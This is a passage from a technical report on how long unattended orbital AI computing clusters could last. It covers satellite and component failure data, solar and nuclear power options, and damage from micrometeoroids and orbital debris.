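Manufacturing defects and failed deployments cause many of the early losses. The later figures are probably too favorable because the curve counts only total failures, and operators tend to retire satellites that already have problems, which removes them from the data before they fail completely.

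Small satellites do much worse. Stephen Jacklin of NASA found that 24 percent of those launched from 2000 to 2016 failed completely and another 11 percent failed partially. SpaceX reported in February 2024 that 17 of the nearly 6,000 Starlink satellites it had launched were in orbit and unable to maneuver, not counting failed satellites that had already burned up. It also announced that it would bring down about 100 older satellites because they shared a flaw that might make them fail.

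GPS records show which parts wear out. Marquis and Riggs, in *Block IIR Lifetimes and GPS Sustainment*, found that of 24 early satellites, nine went out of service because of their atomic clocks, eight because of their reaction wheels and three because of their solar arrays. The reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by spinning faster or slower, had too little lubricant, and later satellites had better ones.

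Marquis and Riggs expected the batteries of the next generation, Block IIR, to last up to 18.5 years. Twelve Block IIR satellites reached orbit, the last in 2004, and five are still in the constellation, according to Mediate's *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (2026). Even if the other seven all failed, average attrition was at most about 4 percent a year, less than half the 9 percent rate for accelerators in Meta's Llama 3 log.

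### Ordinary computers in space

In 2017, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent two standard servers to the International Space Station as Spaceborne Computer-1, which relied on software and spare components instead of extra shielding. Hackaday's *The Space Station Has a Supercomputer Stowaway* (2018) reported that nine of the 20 solid-state drives had failed after little more than a year, or roughly 40 percent a year. With so few drives, the true failure rate over that period could be from 23 to 68 percent.

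The cause of the drive failures is unknown because the pandemic stopped suppliers from completing their analysis, HPE's Mark Fernandez told DatacenterDynamics (*HPE plans second Spaceborne Computer*). Radiation, a bad batch or the station's fluctuating power could be responsible. The servers had redundant copies of all data and lost none.

HPE kept identical machines on Earth for comparison. The servers in orbit had more memory errors, all of which the hardware corrected. One of the two in orbit ran faster, but *Using software to harden computers for* (2023) reports about the same number of corrected errors on both, so slowing a computer down may not protect it from bit flips.

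Spaceborne Computer-2 followed in 2021 with a low-power GPU in one of its servers. The drive maker KIOXIA says that in one set of four drives, two hold identical data and two are spares. *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates* (Fernandez, 2023) shows that the station supplies the computer with power and cooling. Both computers also sat in a pressurized cabin, so they provide little evidence of how servers would work in a vacuum.

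NASA's Ingenuity helicopter used a Snapdragon 801, a phone processor, to navigate on Mars. NASA planned up to five flights, but the helicopter made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024, when it damaged its rotor blades on landing. The processor survived nights of about −80 °C. When a tilt sensor failed in 2022, engineers sent software that used another sensor instead.

The Snapdragon had a light workload, however. All 72 flights together lasted just over two hours. The surface of Mars also receives only about 8 rad of radiation a year, so the chip's dose over three years was about what an accelerator in Google's planned orbit would receive in two months.

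### From a few hundred watts to a megawatt

Voyager and the reference cluster are very different machines. Scientific American's *Voyager Deconstructed* gives the part count and memory of each probe.

| | One Voyager | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 210 W | 1,000,000 W |
| Separate parts | About 65,000 | Millions |
| Computer memory | 70 kilobytes | Tens of terabytes or more |
| Smallest chip features | Several micrometers | Tens of nanometers or less |
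| Chip temperature | Near or below room temperature | Up to about 85 °C |

Temperature may be the difference between Voyager's electronics and modern AI chips that most affects wear. By the Arrhenius relation, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 85 °C wears nearly 100 times as fast as the same chip at 25 °C. Forty-nine years of wear at 25 °C would take about six months at 85 °C. Voyager's larger transistors also need far more charge to flip a bit, and its wider wires resist electromigration better.

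The cluster could have far more parts than a Voyager and still lose few of its accelerators each year. If a Voyager had one serious part failure every five years, the cluster, with 5 million parts of the same quality, would have about 15 a year. If each failure disabled one accelerator, the cluster would lose only 1.5 percent of its accelerators annually. But Voyager's builders selected and tested parts for a long mission, whereas commercial accelerators contain ordinary parts and run much hotter.

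Several of Voyager's methods would still work in a cluster. Voyager has duplicate equipment that software can switch to, computers that engineers can reprogram, and a planned order for shutting down instruments as power declines. A cluster could shed load more easily because its accelerators are interchangeable, whereas each Voyager instrument is unique. The cluster's pumps, power buses and pointing systems would need backups, as Voyager's essential parts do.

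### Whether an AI could replace the ground team

An onboard AI would have some advantages over Voyager's engineers. It would not have to wait 45 hours for a response from the spacecraft, and it could store every design document and test record. Matsumoto lists lost expertise among the mission's problems, along with the lack of a hardware test bed. Only one of Voyager's three types of onboard computer has a simulator. The team shrank from about 50 people to 12, so the workload is modest.

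Spacecraft software already handles some faults without human help. If a Voyager probe receives nothing from Earth for six weeks, its software tries different combinations of radio hardware. If the probe could no longer receive commands at all, a stored program would continue a reduced mission, though neither probe has needed it. In 2014 an automatic restart routine worked on Voyager 1 nearly 20 years after engineers had written it. Gulf Times' *Voyager’s resilience* reports that in October 2024 Voyager 1's fault protection apparently switched the probe to a transmitter it had not used since 1981.

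These routines handle only the faults that engineers anticipated, and some only keep the spacecraft safe until engineers intervene. In April 2026 engineers turned off a Voyager 1 instrument partly because a further drop in power could have triggered an automatic shutdown, which is slow and risky to reverse, according to Fox News' *NASA shuts off Voyager 1 instrument to save power*. A cut-off AI would need to be able to leave every safe mode without a command from Earth.

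NASA tested more flexible software in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. It planned activities and correctly diagnosed simulated faults. It also stopped unexpectedly because of a timing bug, and engineers on the ground had to step in.

An AI also can't diagnose anything while its power is off. In January 2005, controllers found Landsat 5's solar array turned completely away from the Sun and its batteries dangerously low, according to *2005 Landsat Updates* (2005). On a computing satellite, the hardened flight computer would have to handle such an emergency before the AI could restart.

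Software repairs can cause new faults. When the Air Force removed SVN-23 from service in January 2016, a faulty upload disrupted the time signals of 15 other GPS satellites. An AI that controlled a whole fleet could make the same mistake on every satellite at once, so trying each change on one satellite first would be safer. Even perfect diagnosis would help only while a spare or a workaround was still available.

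## Electrical power from sunlight and from reactors

The orbital data centers that companies plan would all run on solar panels. Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say up to eight times as much, but they compare it with a panel on the ground at middle latitudes, where sunlight is weaker.

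Solar cells age slowly, but the equipment that delivers their power to the chips tends to fail sooner. Batteries wear out quickly in orbits with frequent eclipses. A nuclear reactor needs no sunlight, but no reactor in space has yet produced more than a few kilowatts of electricity.

### The size of the array

Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. Good silicon cells turn about 22 percent of it into electricity, and they cover about 90 percent of a panel. A new panel that faces the Sun therefore produces

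1,361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = 269 watts per square meter

At that output the reference cluster needs about 3,700 m² of solar panels, roughly half a soccer field. If cables and voltage converters lose 10 percent of the power, it needs 4,100 m². Heat increases the area further, because silicon cells lose about 0.4 percent of their output for each degree above 25 °C, the temperature at which manufacturers rate them. At the 250 watts per square meter that SpaceX gives for its AI1 satellite, the cluster would need 4,000 m².

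The table shows the area for other cells and distances, before losses in cables and converters.

| Cells | Near Earth | At Mars | At Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin film, 10% efficient | 8,200 m² | 19,000 m² | 221,000 m² |
| Silicon, 22% | 3,700 m² | 8,600 m² | 100,000 m² |
| Triple-junction, 30% | 2,700 m² | 6,300 m² | 74,000 m² |

Triple-junction cells stack three materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. Near Earth, they would need 1,000 m² less panel area than silicon. However, at the prices Forethought gives for long-lived space cells, a megawatt of them would cost $50 million to $100 million, compared with less than $1 million for silicon. Launching the extra 1,000 m² of silicon panel would cost only about $4.5 million at today's $1,500 per kilogram, if each square meter weighed 3 kg.

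Thin-film solar cells need the most area but can be very light. Bargatin and colleagues propose a layer of cadmium telluride 3 micrometers thick between two sheets of plastic. With frames and power electronics, the panels would weigh about 1 kg per kilowatt, or 1 ton for the reference cluster. Nobody has flown such an array at this scale.

### How solar cells lose power

Radiation weakens solar cells mainly by displacing atoms, which does more harm the farther electrons travel through the crystal. Silicon absorbs light weakly, so some of its electrons must cross a tenth of a millimeter or more. Gallium arsenide cells are less sensitive to radiation because their electrons travel only a few thousandths of a millimeter. Heating them to around 100 °C can reverse some of the damage.

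A typical glass cover, 0.1 mm thick, stops protons of up to about 3 MeV. The plastic cover in Bargatin and colleagues' design is a quarter as thick and stops only protons of up to a little over 1 MeV. The design's orbit passes through the lower part of the inner radiation belt, and the team relies on reports that cadmium telluride withstands radiation well.

Ultraviolet light darkens the solar cells' covers and the glue beneath them. Panels are thin, so their temperature can drop by more than 100 °C during an eclipse. The repeated temperature changes cause bending that eventually breaks some of the metal strips connecting the cells. Small impacts also crack cells.

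Contamination is harder to predict. The vapors that discolor radiators also settle on solar panels, where ultraviolet light bonds them to the glass as a dark film. On the research satellite SCATHA, such films grew about ten times as fast on a sunlit surface as on a dark one. In *The Time, Dependence Of The Power Production Capability Of Navstar*, Simburger, Tribble and colleagues considered contamination as a possible reason early GPS satellites had lost power faster than expected.

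Later GPS satellites had the same problem. *Correlation of Telemetered Solar Array Data With Particle Detector Data* (Messenger, Jackson and colleagues, 2011) used more than nine years of radiation readings to calculate how much power the arrays should have lost. The actual output differed so much from the calculation that displaced atoms could not be the only cause of the loss. Even so, GPS World reports that no GPS satellite after the first generation had gone out of service because its arrays failed. A computing satellite full of commercial circuit boards would release a lot of vapor, so its builders should bake the boards in a vacuum before launch and vent the electronics away from the panels.

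### Measured losses

Gustafson and Kerslake, in *International Space Station Solar Array Wing On-Orbit Electrical Performance Degradation Measured*, tracked the current from two of the station's solar wings between December 2000 and February 2003. They corrected for temperature, season and light reflected from Earth. The measurements had an uncertainty of 3.2 percent, so over 26 months they rule out losses above roughly 2 percent a year, but not smaller ones.

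The geostationary figures are more certain. *Solar array degradation on geostationary communications satellites* (Lohmeyer, Aniceto and colleagues, 2018) analyzed data from eleven satellites launched between 1990 and 1998.

| Orbit | Cells | Measured loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Space station, about 400 km | Silicon | 0.15–0.45% |
| Geostationary | Gallium arsenide | 0.44–1.03% |
| Geostationary | Silicon | 0.71–1.69% |

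Designers used to expect silicon arrays to lose 25 percent in ten years. At Lohmeyer and colleagues' rates, the loss would be 7 to 16 percent. They also studied sudden losses during proton storms above 10,000 flux units. The January 2026 storm reached more than three times that level.

Newer cells seem just as predictable. Anikst, Maassarani and colleagues (2013) found in *In-orbit performance of ultra-triple junction solar arrays* that the output of five Boeing arrays in geosynchronous orbit agreed with predictions.

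NASA's Terra satellite observes the Earth from a polar orbit at 705 km, closer to the altitudes planned for data centers. Faust, Andiario and colleagues report that engineers sized its single gallium arsenide array to supply more than 5,000 watts after five years. Terra launched in December 1999 and was still working more than 20 years later.

To supply a full megawatt at the end of a mission, the array has to start out larger:

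| Loss per year | For 5 years | For 10 years | For 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,800 m² | 3,900 m² | 4,100 m² |
| 1% | 3,900 m² | 4,100 m² | 4,500 m² |
| 1.7% | 4,000 m² | 4,400 m² | 5,200 m² |
| 8% | 5,600 m² | 8,500 m² | 19,700 m² |

The last row uses the rate Forethought assumes for cheap silicon cells like those on Starlink satellites. That rate is nearly five times the worst in the geostationary data, but the geostationary satellites had cells made for space, so the comparison can't show that Forethought is too pessimistic.

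If accelerators failed at 9 percent a year, the working ones would still have enough power even if the solar array lost 8 percent of its output a year. After five years, 62 percent of the accelerators would still work and the array would produce 66 percent of its original power. Forethought's 52 percent oversizing of the array therefore makes sense only if spare accelerators replace failed ones.

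### Eclipses and batteries

At 550 km, a satellite that is not in a dawn-dusk orbit can spend 36 of every 96 minutes in the Earth's shadow.

A dawn-dusk orbit has one eclipse season a year. The orbit is tilted about 8 degrees from the poles, and the Earth's axis is tilted 23.4 degrees. Around one solstice the two tilts add up, and the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each orbit. Around the other solstice they partly cancel, and the satellite stays in sunlight. At Google's planned altitude of 650 km, the geometry gives a season of about 88 days, with eclipses lengthening to 20 minutes and then shortening again. The season gets shorter with altitude and disappears at about 1,400 km, so Bargatin and colleagues' orbit at 1,600 km avoids eclipses by only a small margin.

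| Orbit | Eclipses per year | Longest eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| 550 km, not dawn-dusk | Up to 5,500 | 36 minutes |
| 650 km, dawn-dusk | 1,300 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 km, dawn-dusk | None | – |
| Geostationary | 90 | 70 minutes |

Lithium-ion batteries lose some capacity with every charge and discharge, and deep discharges do more damage. Satellites in low orbits therefore often use only about a quarter of their battery capacity. With that limit, the reference cluster would need 2,400 kilowatt-hours of batteries in a 550 km orbit, which would weigh about 16 tons at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. It would also need about 6,200 m² of new solar panels instead of 3,700 m², because the array has to recharge the batteries while it powers the chips.

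A battery that survives 60,000 of these shallow cycles lasts 11 years at 550 km. The same number of cycles would take 46 years in the dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km, although the cells would probably fail from age before then. The International Space Station has depended on replacement batteries, and astronauts finished installing its current lithium-ion set in 2021.

In a dawn-dusk orbit, the cluster could also shut down its accelerators during eclipses. It would lose only about 4 percent of its running time in a year and need only a small battery for the flight computer and heaters. But the repeated cooling and reheating would wear the solder. A joint that survives 3,000 temperature swings of 100 °C should survive about 8,300 swings of 60 °C, or little more than six years at 1,300 swings a year. A somewhat larger battery could keep the chips idling and warm during eclipses.

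A satellite can work after its batteries fail. The amateur radio satellite OSCAR 7 launched in 1974 and stopped transmitting in 1981 when its batteries short-circuited. In 2002 it started transmitting again, apparently because the short circuit had opened, letting the solar panels power the radio directly. It has worked in sunlight ever since, at an altitude of about 1,450 km. A computing satellite would need to be designed to restart this way, without stored energy or a command from the ground.

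### Regulators and drives

Each of the space station's original solar wings has 82 separate strings of cells, so a broken string reduces the wing's power by about 1 percent. But the current from all 82 passes through one regulator. When one of these regulators failed in November 2015, the station lost one of its eight power channels until two astronauts replaced the unit in January 2016. An unattended cluster would need several smaller regulators per array, each with its own strings.

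Motors that turn the panels are another weak point, as the failed drives on Landsat 5 and the GPS satellite SVN-23 showed. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can do without them by keeping its whole body at a fixed angle to the Sun, but it still needs reaction wheels or thrusters to hold that angle. Bargatin and colleagues propose a design that would avoid wheels and thrusters for most of its structure. Gravity keeps a long chain of computers vertical, and each pair of panels forms a shallow V, so the pressure of sunlight turns the panels back if they twist by up to about 25 degrees. The team has tested this only in simulations.

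### How a space reactor works

In a reactor's core, neutrons split uranium-235 nuclei, which releases heat and more neutrons. A reflector around the core sends escaping neutrons back in, and a control rod absorbs enough of them to hold the reaction steady or stop it. Heat pipes or a pumped fluid carry the heat to a converter:

- A thermoelectric converter produces a voltage directly from a temperature difference. It has no moving parts but wastes more than 90 percent of the heat.
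- In a Stirling engine, heat makes a sealed gas push a piston back and forth, which drives a generator.
- In a closed Brayton system, hot gas spins a turbine, gives up its remaining heat to a radiator and returns to the core.

A reactor that converts 25 percent of its heat to electricity must produce 4 megawatts of heat to supply 1 megawatt of electricity, leaving 3 megawatts of waste heat. A two-sided radiator at 227 °C needs about 470 m² of panel to shed that waste heat. At 127 °C it needs 1,150 m², but the converter then gets more electricity out of the same reactor heat. The accelerators also turn the 1 megawatt of electricity into heat, so they need a separate, cooler radiator of about 870 m².

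The core would use up only about 1.5 kg of uranium a year, but it has to contain much more than it burns because the chain reaction stops when too little uranium-235 remains. Schriener and El-Genk (2012) designed a buried lunar reactor, which has not been built, that would produce 1 megawatt of heat for about 20 years. If 25 percent of that heat were converted to electricity, four of these reactors would power the reference cluster.

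A reactor also exposes the chips to neutrons and gamma rays. Builders usually put it at the end of a long boom, with a shield that blocks radiation only toward the spacecraft. NASA's planned lunar reactor must add no more than 5 rem a year to the dose of an astronaut 1 km away, according to Kimani's *NASA Wanted a 100-Kilowatt Reactor on the Moon*. With the same shielding, the dose at 100 meters would be a hundred times higher. If it were mostly gamma rays, chips there would receive up to 500 rad a year, more than three times the dose Google estimates for its planned orbit.

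### Reactors that have run

The United States has flown only one reactor in space, SNAP-10A, which launched in April 1965. It produced about 500 watts with thermoelectric converters, and a pump without moving parts circulated its liquid metal coolant. After 43 days, a voltage regulator elsewhere on the spacecraft failed, and the reactor shut down permanently. A second reactor of the same design ran for more than a year on the ground.

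The Soviet Union flew more than 30 reactors, most of them on radar satellites that each worked for a few months. Its two TOPAZ reactors, launched in 1987, each supplied about 5 kilowatts, so producing a megawatt would take about 200 of them. The longer-lived one ran for 342 days.

NASA and the US Department of Energy tested a small reactor called KRUSTY in Nevada in March 2018. *Space Nuclear Power* (2026), an unsigned briefing, reports that the nuclear run lasted 28 hours. According to the American Nuclear Society, the core produced 1.5 to 5 kilowatts of heat at up to 880 °C, and heat pipes carried it to Stirling engines that generated about 90 watts each. Overall efficiency was about 25 percent. Only two of the eight conversion units were real engines, so the test generated less than 200 watts of electricity.

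KRUSTY adjusted its own power, which was the test's most useful result for an unattended machine. When the engines drew less heat, the core warmed up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the reaction slowed down. The reverse happened when they drew more. The reactor also tolerated simulated failures well. But the test lasted 28 hours, which is too short to show how the fuel, heat pipes and engines would age over ten years.

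The briefing puts the mass of a 10-kilowatt version of the reactor at about 2,000 kg. A hundred of them would produce one megawatt and weigh 200 tons, while a solar array with the same output would weigh 10 tons at 100 watts per kilogram. One large reactor should be far lighter per kilowatt than a hundred small ones, but nobody has built a large one for space.

The plutonium generators on Voyager and Curiosity are the most durable power source in space, but they can't supply a computing cluster. A megawatt would take about 9,000 generators like Curiosity's. By the briefing's estimate, even a tenth as many would use up about 30 years of US plutonium production.

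### NASA's plans in late 2026

NASA has changed the size of its lunar reactor several times. In 2022 it funded three design studies for a 40-kilowatt system that would last at least ten years (*NASA announces Artemis concept awards for nuclear power on moon*). In August 2025, according to Lal and Myers (2025), the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts by early 2030. Kimani reports that Katy Huff, formerly the top nuclear official at the Department of Energy, warned that engineers could not build such a reactor just by scaling up the 40-kilowatt designs.

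In April 2026 the White House lowered the minimum reactor output for 2030 to 20 kilowatts. It moved reactors of at least 100 kilowatts to the 2030s, according to Breaking Defense's *White House wants Pentagon to demo nuclear space power by 2031* (2026). It also told NASA and the Pentagon to hold parallel design competitions, according to Power Magazine.

On 23 November 2026 NASA asked companies for proposals to build Lunar Reactor-1. Bids are due by 21 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA Seeks Proposals for Lunar Reactor-1 Fission System* (2026). Lam (2026), in *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon*, calls it the first reactor designed to provide electricity on the Moon. It should supply 20 kilowatts, be ready for launch by 2030 and run for at least five years. Fifty such reactors would match the reference cluster's demand.

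Some of NASA's reactor requirements resemble those of an isolated computing cluster. Kimani lists five years without maintenance, continued operation after any single failure, and little contact with Earth. An earlier lunar project also assumed no maintenance. Its leader told Reuters Events that the reactor should keep running at reduced power after one fault but would shut down permanently after enough faults.

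The first contract phase for NASA's Moon reactor covers a preliminary design and a test unit with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, according to Freedom Bunker's *NASA Opens Moon Reactor Bidding As Guggenheim Sees Upside In BWXT* (2026). The reactor itself won't run at power until it is on the Moon. Freedom Bunker also reports that Antares Nuclear is developing a space reactor of at least 35 kilowatts for the Pentagon, and that an early Antares test reactor sustained a chain reaction in June 2026.

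NASA intends to fly another reactor sooner, on its Space Reactor-1 Freedom spacecraft, which should leave for Mars in late 2028 with a 20-kilowatt Brayton converter. The spacecraft will also generate 48 kilowatts by other means, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sierra Lobo to build SR-1 Freedom Brayton power converter*. The reactor will start after the craft leaves Earth orbit, shut down while it cruises on solar power, and restart at Mars, but NASA has not decided how much power the reactor will produce or for how long. The restart would be valuable evidence, because a reactor that no one can reach is useless if it can't start again after a fault.

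### Parts that limit unattended life

In a reactor, the converter and the electronics will probably fail before the fuel runs out. Still, a Stirling engine at NASA's Glenn Research Center ran for more than 14 years without maintenance, though it produced less than 100 watts and got its heat from an electric heater. No Brayton converter has operated in space. Connecting several converters to one core would protect against the loss of one, but a leak in a shared coolant loop could still stop the whole reactor. Heat pipes avoid that risk in small reactors, but a 4-megawatt core would need hundreds of them if each carried about 10 kilowatts.

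Solar power has a much better record in space than reactors do. The space station's arrays can generate more than 200 kilowatts in sunlight, the most of any spacecraft. A megawatt on a single spacecraft would be new, but 25 of the 40-kilowatt Starlink satellites described by van Berkel would together produce as much. Near Earth, a fixed array in a dawn-dusk orbit, with many independent regulators and no dependence on batteries, could plausibly outlast most of the accelerators it powers. At Jupiter's distance, the same cluster would need 27 times the panel area. A reactor would be more practical there, but no one has built a large enough one for use in space.

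## Damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris

The solar arrays and radiators that keep a cluster running are also its largest surfaces exposed to micrometeoroids and orbital debris. These particles hit at many times the speed of a rifle bullet, and no crew is available to repair the holes.

Micrometeoroids are grains of rock and dust from comets and asteroids. They reach Earth at about 20 km per second on average. Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages, fragments from explosions and collisions, and flakes of paint. It circles the Earth about as fast as satellites do, so impact speed depends on the angle at which two orbits cross. For randomly oriented orbits, *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) calculates an average impact speed of four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km per second.

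At that speed, a 1 cm ball of aluminum carries about 73,000 joules, as much as a 1.5-ton car at 35 km/h. A 1 mm ball carries a thousandth of that. Shields can stop particles of up to about 1 cm, and satellites can dodge debris larger than about 10 cm because radars track it. Satellites have almost no defense against debris between about 1 and 10 cm.

### How many hits to expect

The expected number of hits λ is the flux *F* (hits per square meter per year) times the area *A* and the time *t*. If hits are independent, the chance of having none follows directly:

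λ = F × A × t

P(no hit) = e^(−λ)

The calculation below uses the Grün model for the meteoroid flux at Earth's distance from the Sun. This is a standard formula available in SPENVIS, an online collection of space-environment models. The calculation also uses a meteoroid density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimeter, as in the European space standard from ECSS (2020). Near Earth, the planet blocks some meteoroids but its gravity attracts extra ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

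The debris flux is a rougher estimate. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) cites an ESA figure of more than a million objects of 1 to 10 cm in low Earth orbit. If a million were spread evenly below 2,000 km, they would hit each square meter of panel about 0.00012 times a year. This may be too high because some of those objects spend much of their time higher up, although debris is denser than average near 800 km. Horstmann, Manis and colleagues compared ESA's and NASA's models for a sun-synchronous orbit at 800 km in *Flux Comparison of MASTER-8 and ORDEM 3.1 Modelled Space Debris Population*. ESA's flux at 1 cm was 2.3 times NASA's, so the table also shows the estimate divided by 2.3.

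The radiator has an area of 800 m² and the solar array 3,700 m². The fluxes include impacts on both faces of a randomly oriented panel.

| Particles | Hits per m² per year | Radiator hits in 10 years | Chance of none | Array hits in 10 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteoroids, 0.1 mm or larger | 2.3 | 18,600 | 0% | 86,000 | 0% |
| Meteoroids, 1 mm or larger | 0.00085 | 6.8 | 0.1% | 31 | 0% |
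| Debris, 1 cm or larger, from ESA's count | 0.00012 | 1.0 | 37% | 4.6 | 1% |
| Debris, 1 cm or larger, divided by 2.3 | 0.000054 | 0.43 | 65% | 2.0 | 14% |
| Meteoroids, 1 cm or larger | 0.0000001 | 0.0008 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Flux falls steeply with size. A meteoroid of at least 1 mm is about 2,700 times rarer than one of at least 0.1 mm.

The table leaves out millimeter-sized debris because the models disagree widely about it. Horstmann and colleagues found that NASA's model gives a density of 1 mm debris up to 100 times that of ESA's model. Radar can't detect most particles this small, and few have hit the surfaces engineers have been able to examine. Matney, Vavrin and colleagues note in *ORDEM 4.0* that no comparable large surfaces have supplied new data since the space shuttle retired in 2011. The gap matters because NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) ranks millimeter-sized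 debris as the most likely to end a mission in low Earth orbit by penetrating a spacecraft.

A radiator's orientation also affects how much debris hits it. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a radiator that stands upright and edge-on to the Sun faces the direction of flight and would take about 50 percent more debris hits than a randomly oriented panel. A radiator parallel to the ground would avoid most debris, which travels nearly horizontally. One face would absorb more of Earth's infrared radiation, but at 60 °C the cluster would need only about 7 percent more radiator area. Meteoroids would still hit the radiator, because they come from all directions.

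### Holes in panels and holes in pipes

On 23 August 2016 a particle hit a solar array on ESA's radar satellite Sentinel-1A, about 700 km up. Engineers noticed a small drop in power and a slight change in the orbit. Pictures from an onboard camera showed a damaged area about 40 cm across, although ESA estimated that the particle measured only millimeters. The satellite kept working. Five such impacts would destroy less than 1 m² of the reference cluster's array. Each might also cut off the string of cells around it, but the array has thousands of separate strings, so the total loss would still be well under 1 percent.

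The Hubble Space Telescope's solar arrays kept supplying power even though particles had gone through the thin panels in more than a hundred places. Astronauts brought one wing back in 1993 and two more in 2002, which gave engineers almost 12 years of impact data, according to Horstmann and colleagues.

Coolant loops are much more fragile. On 14 December 2022, coolant began spraying from a radiator on Soyuz MS-22, a Russian crew capsule docked at the International Space Station. The leak emptied the loop within hours. Russia sent up a replacement capsule, and the damaged one returned without its crew in March 2023.

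Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, reported a hole about 0.8 mm wide in the radiator and blamed a micrometeoroid. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the radiator was on a section that burns up during the return, so engineers had only images and ground tests. In February 2023, less than two months later, the cargo ship Progress MS-21 also lost its coolant, and Roscosmos again blamed an external impact. If such strikes happened once in 20 years on average, the chance of another within two months would be under 1 percent, so a shared manufacturing fault is hard to dismiss.

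A 0.8 mm hole in a cooling loop that holds 100 kg of water at twice atmospheric pressure would leak about 6 grams a second, emptying the loop in under five hours. The accelerators it cools would then have to shut down, even though nearly all of the radiator was undamaged.

### Protecting the coolant

Most of a radiator is solid fin, which works almost as well with holes in it, so only the tubes need protection. If the tubes take up 10 percent of the panel and have bare aluminum walls 1 mm thick, meteoroids alone would pierce them more than a hundred times in ten years, according to a standard penetration formula.

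Aluminum about 6 mm thick stops a 1 mm meteoroid that hits head-on at 20 km per second. Armoring the tubes on both sides to that thickness would add about 2.6 tons, nearly the total mass of Forethought's lightest radiator design. At $100 per kilogram, launching the armor would cost only about $260,000. A Whipple shield gives the same protection with less mass. A thin outer sheet, set some distance from the tube, shatters the particle and spreads its energy over a larger area of the tube wall.

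With either protection, meteoroids would cause an average of about 0.7 punctures in the cluster over ten years. The next table shows how much of the radiator would still work on average if each puncture disabled one loop. The right-hand column adds ten debris punctures for every meteoroid puncture, a ratio chosen for illustration.

| Separate loops | Meteoroids only | Meteoroids and debris |
|---|---|---|
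| 1 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 93% | 47% |
| 100 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Dividing the coolant among many loops therefore helps more than better armor would. However, a hundred pumped loops need at least a hundred pumps, each of which can fail. Heat pipes avoid this trade-off because they have no pumps. If a thousand of them cooled the cluster, one puncture would disable a thousandth of its radiator.

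A large loop can also have valves that isolate a leaking section. If pressure sensors detected the leak and closed the valves within 30 seconds, only about 180 grams of coolant would escape through the 0.8 mm hole. The valves add mass, and each one can also stick or leak.

### Crowded orbits

Armor doesn't protect against a dead satellite or a large fragment, so operators move their satellites out of the way. Thiele and colleagues cite a SpaceX report that Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers between June and November 2025, about one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet. That is a rate of about 36 per satellite per year. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* reports that the International Space Station made 41 such maneuvers between 1999 and April 2025. The difference partly reflects how cautious each operator is.

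China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 weapons test, producing more than 3,500 fragments. In 2009, collision avoidance failed when a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium communications satellite, producing more than 2,300. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that about 2,100 fragments from the test and about 700 from the collision are still in orbit.

Kessler syndrome is a chain reaction in which collisions create fragments faster than air resistance removes them. It can take decades or centuries to develop. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculates how many satellites a constellation can have before it sets off this chain reaction. He assumes that each constellation is in an otherwise empty orbit, that avoidance prevents 99 percent of collisions, and that 1 percent of satellites fail. Even under these assumptions,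 SpaceX's planned million-satellite constellation, Starmind, exceeds the threshold for runaway growth in debris.

Lewis's threshold concerns growth over unlimited time, so it can't be used to predict how soon the debris would become dangerous. But the margin is large. For satellites the size of current Starlinks, his threshold at 700 km is about 16,800. The calculation gives the same outcome for Starmind's much larger satellites, which SpaceX says will weigh 3,000 kg and have a total area of 800 m². If a million satellites each last five years and 1 percent fail, about 2,000 fail every year, although some might still be able to steer.

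If the 800 m² is panel area, centimeter-sized debris would hit a fleet of a million satellites 43,000 to 100,000 times a year, based on the fluxes in the first table. Most hits would go through panels without disabling the satellite, but many would release new fragments.

Gopalan and Honnappa consider how avoidance weakens as debris accumulates. Their model gives the chance α that a satellite fails to avoid a potential collision when there are *q* fragments:

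α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) q/(q + Q)

Here α₀ is the failure rate with very little debris, and *Q* measures the capacity to process warnings. With α₀ at 5 percent, a satellite fails to avoid 52.5 percent of potential collisions once *q* reaches *Q*. The orbit can then jump from a low-debris state to a high-debris one and stay there. In one example, operators have to cut launches to 26 percent below the rate at the tipping point to return to the low-debris state. The parameters are illustrative, and the model assumes that satellites always avoid one another, so it shows how the jump could happen but doesn't predict when.

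SatNews reported in January 2026 that Starlink was lowering 4,400 satellites to reduce the risk from debris. Lower altitudes have less debris because the thicker air removes it sooner, but satellites there need more propellant to stay up.

### When satellites stop maneuvering

Thiele and colleagues calculate how soon two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite suddenly lost control. In their base case, close enough means within 10 meters for two satellites and within 5 meters for a satellite and a piece of debris.

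| Date | Average time to a possible collision |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days |

Not every such approach ends in a collision. Using distances about half as large raises the June 2025 figure to 23 days. The trend is clear with either set of distances, and most of the change comes from the growing number of satellites.

Collisions also become more frequent when satellites lose control more gradually. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) models satellites that fail from radiation after a nuclear explosion. In its central case, within two weeks the average time to a collision falls from about 250 days to 4 days. By then, the model predicts about three collisions and 2,400 new fragments of at least 10 cm.

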